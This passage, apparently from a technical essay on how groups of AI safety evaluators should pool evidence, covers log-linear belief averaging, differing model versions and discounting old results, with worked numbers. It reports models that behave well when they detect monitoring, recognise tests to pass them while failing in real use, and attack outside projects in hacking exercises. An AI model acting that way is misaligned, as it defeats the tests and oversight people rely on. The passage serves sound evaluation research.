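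This evidence arrives after the system has had a chance to do harm. Monitoring can also miss misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff use the model differently from the public. If the model detects that it is being monitored in use, it may behave well for that reason too.

In a network, the developer may be the only evaluator with evidence from real use. Suppose it sees one case from use per round, with the true failure rate of 30%, while four colleagues each run one test per round, with a failure rate of 9%. If all five have equal influence, the group still clears the system after about 63 rounds. To change that conclusion, the developer would have to count at least four cases from use for every test a colleague runs. So the group should not treat cases from use as a fifth set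 of tests. If it is sure that they are representative, it should use them to correct the likelihood models for the tests.

### Different versions under one name

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a system can change while evaluators are testing it. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and tested several variants that shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

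Two evaluators could therefore have correctly reported almost opposite results for "GPT-6.2 Astra". Results also depend on the instructions. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled it out.

Averaging beliefs about different versions of a system gives an answer that depends on who tested which version. Suppose three of five evaluators test a version that fails 30% of the time and two test one that fails 10% of the time. Under the log-linear rule, all five reach odds of 100 to 1 that "the system" is unsafe after about 100 rounds. If only two had tested the worse version, all five would eventually become certain that the system is safe, but they would need about 550 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1.

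Evaluators can fix this by including the version, safeguards and instructions in each hypothesis and pooling beliefs only about the same combination, but this leaves fewer results for each combination. SecureBio's case also violates a more basic assumption of the theory, that the truth stays fixed while the group learns it. SecureBio's report led OpenAI to change the system, which made the finding out of date.

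### Discounting old evidence

Evaluators may not know when a system has changed. Under the log-linear rule, old results keep their full weight, so a group that has been right for a long time is slow to notice a change. *Adaptive Social Learning* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) shows this with ten simulated agents forecasting the weather. The data indicate "sunny" until step 200 and "rainy" from then on. One agent's belief hardly moves until about step 350, when it wrongly switches to "cloudy", and it reaches "rainy" only at about step 550.

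Their solution is to shrink the old belief in every round before averaging:

$$\psi^i_t(\theta)\;\propto\;\mu^i_{t-1}(\theta)^{1-\delta}\,\ell^i(s^i_t\mid\theta)^{\delta},\qquad \mu^i_t(\theta)\;\propto\;\prod_j\psi^j_t(\theta)^{a_{ij}}$$

Here ψ is an evaluator's intermediate belief, which it averages with its neighbours' in the usual log-linear way. The step size δ lies between 0 and 1, and a result k rounds old counts (1 − δ)^k times as much as a new one. In the weather example, the agents now react almost at once.

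*Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (2023) describes a more general form that lets the powers on the old belief and the new likelihood differ. If the new likelihood has a power of 1 and everyone starts from even odds, all the log-odds are 1/δ times as large. The most probable hypothesis stays the same, and the numbers are easier to compare with those from the ordinary log-linear rule.

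Suppose a group tests a safe system for 200 rounds, and an unannounced update then raises its failure rate from 10% to 30%. Under the ordinary rule, the log-odds of "safe" reach about 23.3 on average before the update and then fall by 0.154 per round, so the group keeps believing the system is safe for another 151 rounds. With a step size of 0.05 and new results counted in full, the log-odds level off at 0.116/0.05, or about 2.3, before the update and take only 11 rounds to fall to zero after it.

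Because old results fade, an evaluator never has more evidence than (2 − δ)/δ equally weighted results would provide, so it continues to make errors at a steady rate. The table gives normal approximations of the error rates for an unsafe system, long after any change. In the group of five, each evaluator gives equal weight to all five, and their results are independent.

| Step size | Evidence worth at most | Rounds to notice the update | Lone evaluator wrong | Group of five wrong |
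|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 results | 3 | 23% of the time | 5% |
| 0.05 | 39 results | 11 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 199 results | 50 | under 0.1% | close to 0 |
| 0 | No limit | 151 | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |

Bordignon and colleagues prove that the probability of error falls exponentially as 1/δ grows, where δ is the step size. For any fixed δ, though, the probability stays above zero, and beliefs keep fluctuating however long the group runs.

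Discounting old evidence does not let a group distinguish a safer system from one that has become better at recognising tests. Suppose successive versions all fail 30% of the time in use but pass every test they recognise. If the share of tests they recognise rises from 28% to 70%, observed failures fall from about 22% to 9%. A group that discounts old evidence would switch from "unsafe" to "safe" sooner than one that doesn't.

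It also limits how sure the evaluators can become. With a step size of 0.05, the average log-odds correspond to odds of about 10 to 1 for a safe system and 22 to 1 for an unsafe one. A group that wanted typical odds of 100 to 1 before clearing a system would need a step size of about 0.025 or less, and would then take about 22 rounds to notice the update.

Discounting older results does the most harm when they are reference data, which are already scarce. Suppose an evaluator has ten reference results for "unsafe", one from each of ten successive systems, and reduces the weight by a fifth for each step back in time. The ten results then have a total weight of about 4.5. If fails make up 30% of that weight, a new system that fails 30% of the time scores 2.1 for "unsafe" after endless testing, down from 2.9 without discounting. A system that fails 10% of the time scores 1.06, up from 0.63,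 so the evaluator can no longer reject "unsafe" at any threshold.

When the developer announces a new version, evaluators can avoid discounting by starting a fresh count for that version and using the old version's results as reference data for the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the uncertain likelihood ratio supports that hypothesis, and evaluators have no reason to think that the new version recognises more of their tests, they can add the two counts.
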